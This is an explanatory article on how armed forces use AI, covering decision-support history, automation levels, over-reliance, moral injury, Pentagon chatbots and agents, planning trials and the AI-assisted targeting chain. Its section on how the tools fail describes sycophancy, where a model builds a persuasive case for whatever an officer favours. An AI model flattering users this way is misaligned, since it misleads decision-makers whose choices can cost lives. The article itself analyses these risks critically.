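# Military personnel and AI: human oversight, decision support and the effects of reliance on soldiers

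## Military AI tools and the basic ideas of oversight and reliance

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to write reports, schedule repairs, sort intelligence, plan operations, recommend targets and steer weapons. Most of these tools analyse data and produce an assessment, and a soldier, analyst or commander decides what to do with it. Governments emphasise this human decision. The United States has a national policy of human oversight over the use of force, and by October 2024 nearly 60 countries had endorsed a political declaration on responsible military AI (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026, *What is Human in Judgment?*). The declaration urges states to train the people who use or approve these systems to understand their capabilities and limits.

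Whether people can provide that oversight depends on the software, how much they trust it, how much time they have, and how the work affects them over months and years.

### From logistics to language models

A military decision-support system is software that analyses data and offers commanders assessments, rankings or recommendations, which they can accept or reject. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces such systems to the 1970s, when they relied on decision trees that specialists wrote by hand.

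The best-known early example in the US military is the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART), which planned the movement of troops and cargo between continents. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, conceived it as a testbed. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the US Transportation Command had to move an army to Saudi Arabia. *Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART) Final Functional Description* (Berliner, Thacker and McCormack, 1992) records that developers worked on DART intensively that autumn, and that the Transportation Command and the European Command used it during the winter of 1990–91. In *DART* (Hedberg, 2002), the team's leader says the team completed an 18-month project in ten weeks.

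A DART planner usually started with an existing plan for a hypothetical operation and changed it to fit the new crisis. *Using Spoken Language to Facilitate Military Transportation Planning*, by Bates, Ellard and colleagues, describes an unclassified version of the database with about 20,000 cargo records and 9,000 unit records, each with an origin, a port of departure, a port of arrival, a destination and several dates. The planner edited the records and ran a simulation to see whether the available ships and aircraft could deliver everything on time. If they could not, the planner tried again. The output was only a revised database for other staff to work from. Bates and colleagues, who worked for one of the firms that built DART, credit the new workstations with cutting routine plan analysis from three days to one, but their source for the figure is a personal communication. DARPA later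 claimed that DART had repaid thirty years of the agency's spending on AI.

Project Maven brought AI into intelligence work. Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work founded it on 26 April 2017 with a memo, *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (Department of Defense, 2017), in which he wrote that the department needed "to do much more, and move much faster". The immediate problem was that drone video arrived faster than analysts could watch it. Breaking Defense (2017) wrote that this was not an AI "with its finger on the launch button". The team began with six members, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, and its software was soon in use against the Islamic State group. According to a Department of Defense news article, the first task was to recognise 38 classes of object.

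Project Maven began by sorting video, and within nine years it had become part of how the US military chooses what to strike. Its name survives in the Maven Smart System, the military's main AI-enabled platform for intelligence, targeting and command, which Palantir built. Kahn and colleagues write that US Central Command reportedly used the system in the 2026 war against Iran to bring information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days.

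The newest of these tools are large language models, the technology behind chatbots. They learn from huge quantities of text and can answer questions, draft documents and run tasks. The Pentagon set up a task force to study them in August 2023, and the US Air Force opened an experimental chatbot to its staff in June 2024. The department-wide platform GenAI.mil followed in December 2025. Military use of the models has since spread beyond paperwork. Court filings in June 2026 revealed that a government version of Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company xAI, had run inside the Maven Smart System during the operations against Iran.

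### What the tools do, and which of them act

Wood and colleagues argue that people should stop debating "military AI" as one thing, because an objection to one system often doesn't apply to another. A face-recognition service may make more mistakes with some ethnic groups than with others. A program that transcribes intercepted radio traffic doesn't process faces, but it may mistake a harmless local expression for a threat. For human oversight, it is most useful to sort the tools by what happens after they produce an output.

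In administration, a language model drafts a memo or summarises a regulation, and someone reads it and signs. Some newer tools carry out a series of office tasks on their own. In logistics and maintenance, software uses engine temperatures, structural loads and repair logs to estimate which part will fail next, and a maintenance officer decides whether to ground the aircraft.

Intelligence tools look for patterns in more material than people could read. Palantir's MetaConstellation combines satellite, radar and acoustic data with social media posts and can alert a user when something matches a rule the user has set. A system from the company Primer picks Russian speech out of noisy audio, then translates and summarises it. Planning tools go beyond describing the situation by generating and ranking possible courses of action.

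CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, separates forecasts based on physical laws from forecasts of what people will do. Most of DART's calculations were of the first kind, as is an estimate of how long a ship needs to cross the Atlantic. Good models are lacking for the second kind, such as what an enemy commander will do next, and data about war are scarce. A planning tool may display both kinds of forecast in the same way, even though the difference matters a great deal.

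Target-recommendation systems also only advise, but their advice is about whom or what to attack. According to journalists who interviewed intelligence officers, Israel's Lavender gives each person in a database a risk score based on things like phone patterns, social media connections and frequent changes of address. Its companion, Gospel, proposes buildings and infrastructure as targets. Israel says that a human operator must approve every strike. Wood and colleagues point out that an intelligence tool and a targeting tool can make the same error equally often. The consequences differ, though, and a targeting tool also lets people hand over part of the decision about who might die.

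An autonomous weapon selects and attacks a target without further human input. Simple versions, such as missiles that home in on radar transmitters, have existed for decades, and newer ones use image recognition. The South Korean anti-tank missile Cheongeom uses an algorithm trained on more than 800,000 image frames and can lock on to a fixed target in an emergency without its operator. Wood and colleagues calculate that this many frames would make less than ten hours of film and ask whether that is enough. Chosen still images vary far more than successive frames of a film, so the comparison is a little unfair, but the number of images is very little evidence of how a missile will behave on an unfamiliar battlefield. Ukrainian firms sell modules that let a drone finish its attack on a target a person has picked, even after jamming has cut the link to the pilot.

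Training and health tools are harder to categorize. Software can play the enemy in a simulator or tutor a recruit. If it performs badly, the trainee may learn the wrong thing, but nobody outside the exercise is at risk. Medical tools can advise a medic on which casualty to treat first, while a chatbot that a soldier talks to about sleeplessness responds to the soldier directly, usually with no clinician in between.

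### Levels of automation

Military writing usually describes human control with three phrases. With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person approves the action. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the system acts and nobody can intervene.

Engineers had a finer scale long before. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied how to divide work between a computer and a person operating an underwater vehicle's arms and sensors from a distance. Their ten-level scale became standard, mostly in the version that Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published in 2000. The table applies it to an air-defence crew who see an unknown aircraft on the radar and must work out whether it is a friend or an enemy, and whether to fire.

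| Level | What the software does | What the operator does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing beyond showing the radar track | Works out the identity from speed, height, route and radio calls, then decides |
| 2 | Lists every possible identity and response | Weighs them all |
| 3 | Narrows the list to a few | Chooses among those left, and has to notice if the right one is missing |
| 4 | Suggests one answer: "enemy, engage" | Checks the suggestion, then acts or refuses |
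| 5 | Fires if the operator approves | Says yes or no |
| 6 | Fires after a set time unless the operator objects | Looks for a reason to stop it before time runs out |
| 7 | Fires, then reports | Learns of the shot afterwards and can only affect the next one |
| 8 | Fires, and reports if someone asks | Has to think of asking |
| 9 | Fires, and reports only if its programming calls for it | May never find out |
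| 10 | Does everything and ignores the operator | Nothing |

The human is in the loop up to level 5 and on the loop at level 6. From level 7 the human is out of the loop, at least for that shot. These terms don't reflect an earlier change in the operator's task, from forming a judgement at level 1 to reviewing an existing one at level 4. Reviewing is a different mental task and perhaps an easier one to do badly. Control also depends on time and information. An operator at level 5 with five seconds and no view of the raw radar data may have less real control than one at level 6 with two minutes and all the data.

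Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens added a refinement that is important for targeting. They split a task into four stages, each of which can have its own level of automation: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In the air-defence post, sensors might collect the data automatically and software might label the aircraft, while firing stays entirely manual. The post then has a human in the loop by any definition, but the person firing sees a red symbol marked "enemy" that the system produced without human involvement.

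Some designers object to the single scale because it assumes that the person loses whatever control the computer gains. A display that shows why the software chose "enemy", and which readings suggest otherwise, could add automation while also strengthening the operator's judgement.

### Trusting the machine too much or too little

Over-reliance means depending on a system more than its accuracy on the task justifies. It can arise without any change in the user's habits if the system becomes less accurate. For example, a crew that accepts nearly every label the system assigns may be acting sensibly in clear conditions but over-relying once an enemy starts jamming the radar.

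Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's wrong advice, or to miss a problem because the machine gave no warning. Following bad advice is an error of commission. For example, the software marks an airliner as an enemy and the operator fires, despite a radio call that should have raised doubts. Missing the problem is an error of omission, as when a hostile aircraft approaches, no alarm sounds, and the operator, who would once have watched the track, does nothing. Kahn and colleagues, like many others, use "automation bias" almost interchangeably with over-reliance, but the narrower sense is useful because experimenters can count the mistakes it covers.

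Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when that advice is right or more reliable than the alternative. For example, an operator might overrule a correct "civilian" label on a hunch, which can be just as deadly as automation bias. Kahn and colleagues note that someone strongly prone to automation bias cannot also be strongly averse to algorithms, but someone without the bias is not necessarily averse, so the two are not simply opposites.

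Trainers and designers hope for calibrated trust, which rises and falls with the system's actual accuracy. Suppose the software labels 98 of 100 aircraft correctly without jamming but only 70 with it. A well-calibrated operator checks far more of the labels under jamming, but must first know that accuracy has dropped, which the software may not show.

Two further terms describe what happens over a longer period. Cognitive offloading is using a tool to do part of one's thinking or remembering, as people do with a calculator or a map application, and it is often harmless. Deskilling is losing an ability, or never acquiring it, because a tool does the work.

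### Three different harms

Moral injury is lasting distress from doing, failing to prevent or witnessing acts that violate one's moral beliefs. People often confuse it with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), a psychiatric diagnosis that requires exposure to actual or threatened death, serious injury or sexual violence. PTSD typically brings intrusive memories, avoidance and heightened alertness. Moral injury is not itself a diagnosis, and it centres on guilt, shame and a sense of betrayal. A person can have both, but an analyst who was never in danger can still suffer moral injury over a target he or she approved from thousands of kilometres away.

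Arguments about military AI tend to conflate three worries. The first is harm to others, such as when an air-defense post shoots down an airliner. The second is harm to the force's competence, because a crew that has only ever approved the software's labels cannot identify an aircraft once jamming or a cyberattack disables the software. The third is harm to the soldier, such as an operator who fires and later learns that civilians were on board.

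An AI tool can improve one outcome while worsening another. Very accurate software might save civilians while the crew's own skill declines because they seldom need it. Adding a human approval step might catch some errors, but it also gives one person an act to feel guilty about. An operator can be deeply troubled by a strike that was lawful and hit the right target. Researchers can count wrong identifications in an afternoon's experiment, but they have to follow the same people for a long time to find out whether officers lose skill or whether analysts are still distressed years later.

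## Chatbots and agents in staff work, planning and training

Most American service members can use AI chatbots at their desks through GenAI.mil, a Pentagon website. It went live on 9 December 2025 for about three million soldiers, civilian employees and contractors, at first with a version of Google's Gemini. *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes a hasty launch. A pop-up reading "I want YOU to use AI" appeared on office computers, and at least one senior Army official wondered whether hackers had put it there. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then sent a memo telling everyone to make AI part of their daily routine.

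Within two months the site had more than a million users, according to *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*, a press release from the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. On 31 August 2026 the Pentagon added OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government. According to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026), Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, is missing because the company and the Pentagon disagreed over contract terms. Anthropic wanted to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and use in lethal autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon demanded freedom to use the model for any lawful purpose.

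Officials give conflicting figures for current use of GenAI.mil. James Mazol, a deputy under secretary, said on 22 September that 1.7 million people had used the site and about half a million used it nearly every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users' as Pentagon pushes forward*). A day later the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, spoke of up to two million people a week (MeriTalk, *Pentagon Official*). Both totals can't be correct, because weekly users can't outnumber the people who have ever logged in. Mazol's half million is more useful because it leaves out people who tried the site once and never went back.

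Military personnel use GenAI.mil mostly for ordinary office work. According to BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot*, early users praised the site for writing memos, making slides and drafting award nominations, though some thought it offered nothing that commercial products didn't. ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon Partners With OpenAI to Add ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* lists OpenAI's intended tasks for ChatGPT, which include summarising policy, drafting contract documents and producing compliance checklists.

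Users can also build agents. An agent is a language model with standing instructions, reference documents and sometimes access to other software, so users don't have to explain a repeated task each time. Staff built 100,000 of them in about two weeks in spring 2026, and by June the Department of Defense counted hundreds of thousands. Many are probably little more than a saved set of instructions, but others are more autonomous. Terrill (2026), in *Pentagon ready to deploy Salesforce AI agents for admin tasks*, reports that the software company Salesforce won approval for autonomous agents at the Army's Human Resources Command. Army Cyber Command is assembling a team of agents to defend and attack networks. Its commander says a person still checks all the agents' work, but MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* describes a plan to let them do more alone as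 they prove reliable.

### Hours saved, and who counts them

In November 2026, MeriTalk reported that Capt. Ryan Hetrick, who leads the Pentagon's generative AI task force, had described large time savings from two agents. The task force built the first in a tent at Fort Campbell, Kentucky, beside soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division. By his account, it cut a cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15. The second, for the White House task force on the football World Cup, cut the time to produce a spot report (a short message about something that has just happened) from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds, he said.

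Senior civilians give similar accounts. In DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026), technology chief Emil Michael cites an annual report to Congress that used to take 200 hours of staff time and now takes five. Jacob Glassman, a deputy assistant secretary, told a conference that a team that had shrunk used GenAI.mil to produce its best report in five years, but he didn't name the report. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026) also records Glassman's view that there may never be "cold, hard metrics" for such gains, just as there were none for the switch from typewriters to word processors.

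These figures are plausible because language models are good at drafting and summarising, and a spot report has a fixed format. But each figure comes from someone who built or promotes the tool, and none of these people gives an error rate or counts the time spent checking, which can be considerable. Crispin Burke, a retired Army helicopter pilot, finds in *GenAI.mil* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) that ChatGPT produces a 70 per cent product from scratch within seconds, but that a finished product takes real effort and someone who already knows the subject. Some of the pressure to use the tools has little to do with their quality. Glassman linked their spread to staff losses through a resignation programme and to the extra work of the war with Iran.

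Officers have long put off writing evaluations and counselling statements, and a chatbot makes both quick to write. But Burke suspects that some subordinates would rather have no feedback than feedback from a machine, even if it were accurate.

### Chatbots that answer from the Army's own files

Two narrower Army tools answer questions from an approved set of documents. One, Staff Sgt. Star, helps recruiters with questions such as which waiver an applicant with an unusual history needs. Dietz (2026) reports in *AI-powered chatbot helps streamline Army recruiting* that it had about 12,000 authorised users in July 2026 and was expected to have as many as 28,000 by November. Developers load regulations and policy documents into the system and delete them when they go out of date. The Army says the chatbot spares senior recruiters and station commanders many routine questions. Its developers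 now want it to carry out tasks as well as answer questions.

VictorBot is the chatbot in VICTOR, a U.S. Army platform that also includes a forum for soldiers. A soldier might ask how to set up electronic warfare equipment for a mission. The chatbot searches the forum and Army records, writes an answer and cites the posts it used, so the soldier can read what other units reported. IBTimes UK's *US Army Builds First AI Chatbot for Troops*, which draws on an interview in *WIRED*, reports that the chatbot uses more than 500 repositories of material, some of it from the wars in Ukraine and Iran. Lt. Col. Jon Nielsen, the officer in charge, says brigades keep repeating one another's mistakes because the lessons stay inside the unit that learned them. The U.S. Army's *US Army Combined Arms Command advances AI-powered knowledge platform, VICTOR* (2026) says a first group of soldiers and civilians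 began testing VICTOR in August, with a wider launch planned for the autumn.

### Drafting a course of action

Planning is more demanding than answering questions. A course of action is a candidate plan that sets out which units do what, where and when to achieve the commander's aim. A staff normally writes several and compares them, and the commander picks one. One of the US Air Force's test problems, for example, was to protect a disabled Navy ship drifting at sea.

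*COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024) describes a system from the US Army's research laboratory that takes mission information from the staff as text and images and adds excerpts from military doctrine. The system puts all of this in the prompt, so nobody has to retrain the model. For the drifting ship, the staff would supply its position and drift, the aircraft and vessels within reach, their fuel and weapons, what the staff knows about the enemy, and the commander's limits, such as an order not to fire first.

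The model then writes a plan that fits this material and the patterns it learned in training. One option might send a destroyer to escort the ship while fighters patrol overhead, and another might rely on jamming and a fast tow. The planner can ask for more options, or have the model rank them by speed, risk and fuel. A language model doesn't calculate fuel consumption as a flight-planning program does, so unless it can call on such a program, its figure may only look plausible. With COA-GPT, the commander reviews the drafts and can send them back for changes before approving one.

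The usefulness of the result depends on the staff's checks. Staff have to confirm that every unit in the plan exists and is available, that the distances and timings work, and that two parts of the plan don't need the same tanker aircraft at the same time. They also have to check whether the sensors and weapons suit the weather, and whether the plan complies with the commander's limits and the law. They need to check the ranking separately, because a small change in the weight given to risk can change which plan ranks first. The hardest task is noticing a good option that the model didn't generate.

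The Pentagon wants this kind of help in real headquarters. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) describes Thunderforge, a Defense Department project that combines language models with simulations and wargames to assist planners.

### Trials against unaided staffs

Software was matching human planners long before chatbots. *Coalition-based Planning of Military Operations* (2016) reports a trial from the early 2000s of a program called CADET, which turned a sketch of a course of action into a detailed timetable for a brigade. The researchers took five scenarios from US Army exercises, along with the timetables that human staffs had written for them. Nine serving officers, mostly colonels and lieutenant colonels, graded the human and computer versions without knowing which was which. To hide the difference, the researchers typed up the handwritten timetables and gave some of the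 computer's work a human style, according to *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* (2016).

The best-known recent trials are the Air Force's DASH experiments, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. In each, companies had about two weeks to build planning tools, which then competed against military crews in Las Vegas. DASH-2, in July 2025, covered matching aircraft and weapons to targets. DASH-3, in September 2025, gave American, British and Canadian personnel broader problems, including the drifting ship.

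| Trial | People without the software | With the software | Quality of the plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| CADET, early 2000s | About 16 person-hours | About 20 minutes | Nearly equal grades |
| DASH-2, July 2025 | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds | Some of the software's plans would not have worked |
| DASH-3, September 2025 | About 19 minutes | Under a minute | 48% of human plans viable, against 97% for the best tool |

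Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculates that the DASH-2 software was 400 times as fast as the unaided crew, but that ratio counts bad plans as well as good ones. The errors were subtle. A general on the project told The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* that some plans chose an infrared-guided weapon for a cloudy day. According to the Department of Defense, a single change to one algorithm would have raised the software's share of valid recommendations from 70 per cent to more than 90. Without that change, staff would have had to find the three bad recommendations in every ten. If a planner needs two minutes to check each plan, checking ten takes 20 minutes, longer than the unaided crew spent writing three.

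The DASH-3 result looks much better for the machines, but the comparison is less even than it seems. The Air Force's own account, Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, compares the best tool with the human average and gives no scores for the other tools. Col. John Ohlund, who oversaw the experiment, listed further caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately gave people unfamiliar problems under stress, with about 20 pages of new material to absorb. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The company behind the winning tool had cleaned up the spreadsheets and reworked the written briefing so that its software could read them, and the sub-minute time excludes that work. Human operators also had to add the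 effects of weather by hand because the simulation could not fully handle them, and weather had caused problems for the software in DASH-2.

Still, remembering every missile's range under pressure is an advantage, and staffs in a war do face unfamiliar problems. Ohlund's team saw no invented facts during DASH-3. However, none of the tools was ready for operational use, and writing courses of action is one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for producing an executable plan. CADET has the most convincing design of these trials because its judges did not know who had made each plan. All of the trials scored the plans, so the published scores don't measure how often a tired staff would spot the infrared weapon on a cloudy day.

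### Language models in crisis wargames

Officers can agree on whether a brigade's timetable is right, but nobody knows the correct move in a political crisis. Researchers therefore ask whether language models make the same choices as human experts in a crisis.

Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, gave a crisis wargame to human experts and had language models simulate the same players. The two groups mostly agreed at a high level but differed significantly in individual actions and strategic tendencies, and the models also differed from one another. The models' choices did not change significantly when the researchers described the simulated players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths. This is a serious flaw in a tool for predicting how an opponent will behave, because real crises depend heavily on who is making the decisions.

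The models in that study are now several generations old. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) points to newer work in which leading models reason about strategy and weigh the risk of escalation in simulated crises. A model could give very good arguments for its recommendations and still tend towards moves that experienced officials would avoid, so a headquarters that wants to use one would have to test that model on the kind of crisis the headquarters handles.

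### How the tools fail

The best-known failure of language models is inventing facts. A model produces text that is likely to follow the text before it, and a made-up regulation number can look as likely as a real one. The usual remedy is retrieval, in which the software looks up relevant documents and the model answers from them. VictorBot and Staff Sgt. Star both work from approved material in this way. Retrieval helps a great deal, but the model can still misread a document, and a citation helps only soldiers who open the cited document. Military jargon adds to the risk, as Ohlund acknowledged, because a general-purpose model may not know what an acronym means in a particular service.

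Retrieval also makes answers depend on how current the files are. Staff Sgt. Star's developers can fix this by deleting an old waiver rule, but a forum is harder to keep current. A post about beating a certain jammer may be accurate in March and dangerous by June, once the enemy has changed the equipment, and the citation will look just as reliable. Some early users of GenAI.mil had a related concern that Gemini drew by default on stored Google search results.

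Sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, is harder to notice because the answer may contain no false statements. An officer who asks why the northern route is best will probably get a good case for it. Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger now at the think tank Center for a New American Security, told *WIRED* that sycophancy would be especially worrying in intelligence analysis. IBTimes UK cites a February 2026 Princeton paper which found that ordinary chatbot conversations made people more confident without bringing them closer to the truth.

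Senior officers may be particularly exposed. In October 2025 Maj. Gen. William "Hank" Taylor, who commanded the US Eighth Army in South Korea, told reporters that "chat and I" had become "really close lately". In U.S. Forces Korea's *Maj. Gen. William D. "Hank" Taylor AUSA Media Roundtable Transcript* (2025), he speaks in rather vague terms of asking about decision-making and trying to build models for personal decisions that affect "not only me but my organization" and its readiness. Many headlines went further and suggested that a chatbot was helping to run an army. In The Blaze's *US Army says it is not replacing 'human decision-making' with AI*, the Eighth Army says that the general was only learning and exploring, and used no AI tool for personnel, operational or command decisions.

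The episode is therefore weak evidence that generals hand decisions to chatbots, but it does show that a senior commander found one useful for thinking about choices. Burke explains why such use could go wrong. People tend to be less candid with officers as they rise in rank, and a chatbot has only the officer's account to work from, while a staff officer who disagrees may know something the general left out.

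Sensitive information can leak in two ways, the simpler being that someone pastes it into a system that isn't approved to hold it. GenAI.mil may hold sensitive but not classified information, and ChatGPT Mil keeps its data in the government's environment and doesn't use it for training. Those protections can't stop a user from typing in classified information. Cody (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Rush Is Creating a Security Weakness*, argues that people disclose more to a friendly chatbot than to a form, and that they will become less cautious as using one becomes a habit. Cody cites no major breach through the site, so this remains a forecast.

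The other form can occur even when no user is careless. Garrett Lee, of the software company Broadcom, gives a hypothetical case in which an AI system has legitimate access to maintenance schedules, supply records and deployment plans. Someone asks which units will struggle to be ready over the next 60 days, and the system produces a list of the force's weak points that no single document contained. The Pentagon plans to put leading models on its secret and top-secret networks as well. Staff could then do more sensitive work on approved networks, but the models would also have more information to combine.

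### Training and education

Soldiers need training on these tools, and demand for it has exceeded supply. In June 2026 about 50,000 people had signed up for courses on GenAI.mil, roughly one for every thirty of the 1.5 million users Michael claimed at the time, and others were on a waiting list.

The tools can also do some of the training. *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) lists negotiation practice, in which the model plays the other side, and exercises in which it supplies an enemy's reactions. A trainee could rehearse a tense talk with a village leader more times than a human role-player would tolerate. The list contains ideas rather than results, because the researchers got it by asking Microsoft's chatbot Copilot. The finding by Lamparth and colleagues is also a concern for training. If a model plays pacifists and aggressors the same way, trainees will practise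 against the same opponent whatever role it is given.

Soldiers have tried EdgeRunner, a chatbot that runs without a network connection, in field exercises at Fort Carson and Fort Riley. In *AI in Military Education*, Augier and Porchia argue that teachers should bring AI into lessons but make sure students still do the thinking, because an officer who has only ever read AI summaries may struggle when a situation is ambiguous.

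### Outside the United States

There is far less public evidence on everyday use by other armed forces, and much of it concerns prototypes. Taylor said that South Korean military organisations were running their own AI experiments. The Brazilian Air Force funded *Offline Multimodal Large Language Models for Decision Support in Air Operations* (2026), a study of language models that run without an internet connection, in which military analysts took part as volunteers.

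*Data Analysis and Performance Evaluation of Simulation Deduction Based on LLMs* (2025) describes MilChat, an offline assistant that answers questions about enemy equipment. Its developers took Qwen, a publicly downloadable model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and trained it further on military data. The version they used is small enough to run on a single good graphics card, so an army doesn't need a large contract to give its soldiers a chatbot.

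## How AI-assisted targeting works

Targeting is the series of steps in which armed forces find a possible target, identify it, decide whether to attack it, choose a weapon, strike and check the result. Soldiers often call it the kill chain. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang explain in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (2024) that software can assist at every step. A single strike may therefore depend on several programs and many people.

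In a 2020 exercise at Fort Liberty, North Carolina, a program scanned satellite images and suggested a decommissioned tank as a target. Soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps confirmed the choice, and the system sent a message to a truck-mounted rocket launcher, according to OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024).

The corps refined the Maven Smart System through exercises of this kind, and Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026) reports that every US combatant command now uses it. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, estimates that it has roughly 80,000 users, based on a count of 20,000 in May 2025 and Palantir's claim that the total doubles every six months. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about the project, said in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on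 Iran* at the end of March 2026 that it had more than 25,000 accounts. Manson's figure is safer because it doesn't depend on Palantir's claimed growth rate.

To see how the steps fit together, suppose the target is a missile launcher on a lorry parked beside a warehouse at the edge of a town.

### Collecting data and detecting objects

Maven takes in drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and documents. Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets* counts more than 150 kinds of sensor, and CSIS gives 179 data sources for US Central Command's version in 2024. The software puts all of this on one map, whereas analysts used to consult separate systems and sometimes worked from printouts. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, says they spent 97 per cent of their time gathering data and three per cent analysing it.

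People still decide where to send drones and which databases to connect, and someone has to keep the records current. An old record can look the same as a new one on the map. Outdated intelligence apparently put a school in the Iranian city of Minab on the US target list in February 2026.

The detection software is a neural network trained on labelled images. It passes small filters over each image, combines the patterns they detect (edges, then wheels, then the outline of a vehicle) and produces a box, a label and a confidence score. In Maven, a yellow box appears around the object, and an analyst confirms or rejects the label. Someone has to set the confidence threshold above which a box appears. The screen fills with false alarms if the threshold is too low, but if it is too high, a launcher under camouflage netting gets no box and an analyst who looks only at boxes will miss it.

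There appears to be no current public figure for Maven's accuracy, and figures for older versions vary widely. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* gives about 80 per cent after a week of the first combat trials. Manson's book puts the first generation of models below 30 per cent in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and at times below 10. Military Times repeats Pentagon data, which Bloomberg published in 2024, that put Maven at about 60 per cent and human analysts at 84 per cent, with Maven falling below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. CSIS says performance has improved dramatically since 2024 but gives no number.

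The confidence score can be wrong too. In 2021 an experimental US Air Force targeting program was correct about 25 per cent of the time in real conditions while reporting 90 per cent confidence. A general blamed the training data. Users can sometimes notice when a program becomes less accurate. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024) describes soldiers who saw an algorithm get worse as the weather changed and worked with its developers to improve it. This is easier in an exercise, where the organisers know what the targets are, than in a war.

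Even a good accuracy figure can mislead when the target is rare. For example, software might examine 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are missile launchers. If it flags 95 per cent of the launchers and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other vehicles, it will produce 95 correct alerts and 495 false ones. Only about one alert in six is a launcher, so the analyst who reviews them has a much harder job than "95 per cent accurate" suggests.

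### From an object to a target

A correct detection shows that a lorry is there, but not whether it carries a missile or belongs to the enemy. To find out, staff compare the detection with other information, such as earlier images of the site, intercepted radio traffic and lists of protected places. Software can make these matches in seconds, but an analyst has to judge whether they prove anything. For example, a phone that once belonged to a soldier may now be used by his brother.

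*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) draws on Manson's book to describe Maven's part in the October 2019 raid in Syria on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Near the village of Barisha, the software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor named Barakat later told NPR that he and two friends had been driving home from work at an olive press. The friends died and Barakat lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim of harm. If his account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle, and the mistake was treating the people inside as a threat.

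The early software could do little to help with that judgement. Manson says Microsoft, one of the companies building the algorithms, at one point reduced the categories to "people" and "vehicles" because finer ones were too difficult. An object might occupy only three pixels. Unlike experienced drone analysts, the algorithms could not tell a weapon on someone's shoulder from a basket of groceries. They have since improved, but a "person" label doesn't show whether someone is a fighter or a civilian.

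Large language models help with the next step, ranking targets. According to CSIS, language models in Maven can answer analysts' questions, find patterns across thousands of detections and help develop courses of action. Military Times reports that Anthropic's Claude ranked targets by strategic importance and drafted a legal justification for each strike. An unnamed official told Manson that language models made targeting five times as fast, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. Nobody has published how the official measured this.

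A target's ranking depends on the staff's priorities. A launcher might come first if they want to protect an airfield that night, and fiftieth if they want to cripple the enemy's fuel supply. A person therefore has to check the priorities as well as the list. A draft legal justification needs a different check, because a language model can write a persuasive case for a weak target as easily as for a strong one.

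The model may also change. After its contract dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon labelled the company a "Supply Chain Risk", and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. Maven has already run a second model, Grok. Analysts who have learned where one model tends to go wrong may have to relearn this for the next, even if the interface looks the same.

### Weapon, approval, strike and assessment

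Once an analyst nominates the launcher, it goes onto a digital target board. A tool called the AI Asset Tasking Recommender then proposes aircraft, ships or ground launchers that could attack it. Users can compare the options by distance, fuel and time to strike, and a person picks one. This work once took eight or nine separate systems. People moved information between them by hand and could mistype a coordinate at each transfer.

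The fastest option may not be the safest for people in nearby houses. The recommendation is also only as good as the information about what is available. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said the Iran war had shown the need to plan around a 90-day picture of munitions stocks.

The approving officer sees a single package containing the location, the images, the reasons for the identification, the proposed weapon and the expected damage. This saves time, but it can also hide uncertainty. A detection with a score of 62 per cent may reach the officer as "missile launcher", and what looks like a second source may be a report based on the first. A careful officer asks for the original video, orders another look or refuses approval. A human is in the loop whether the officer takes one of these steps or approves after a glance.

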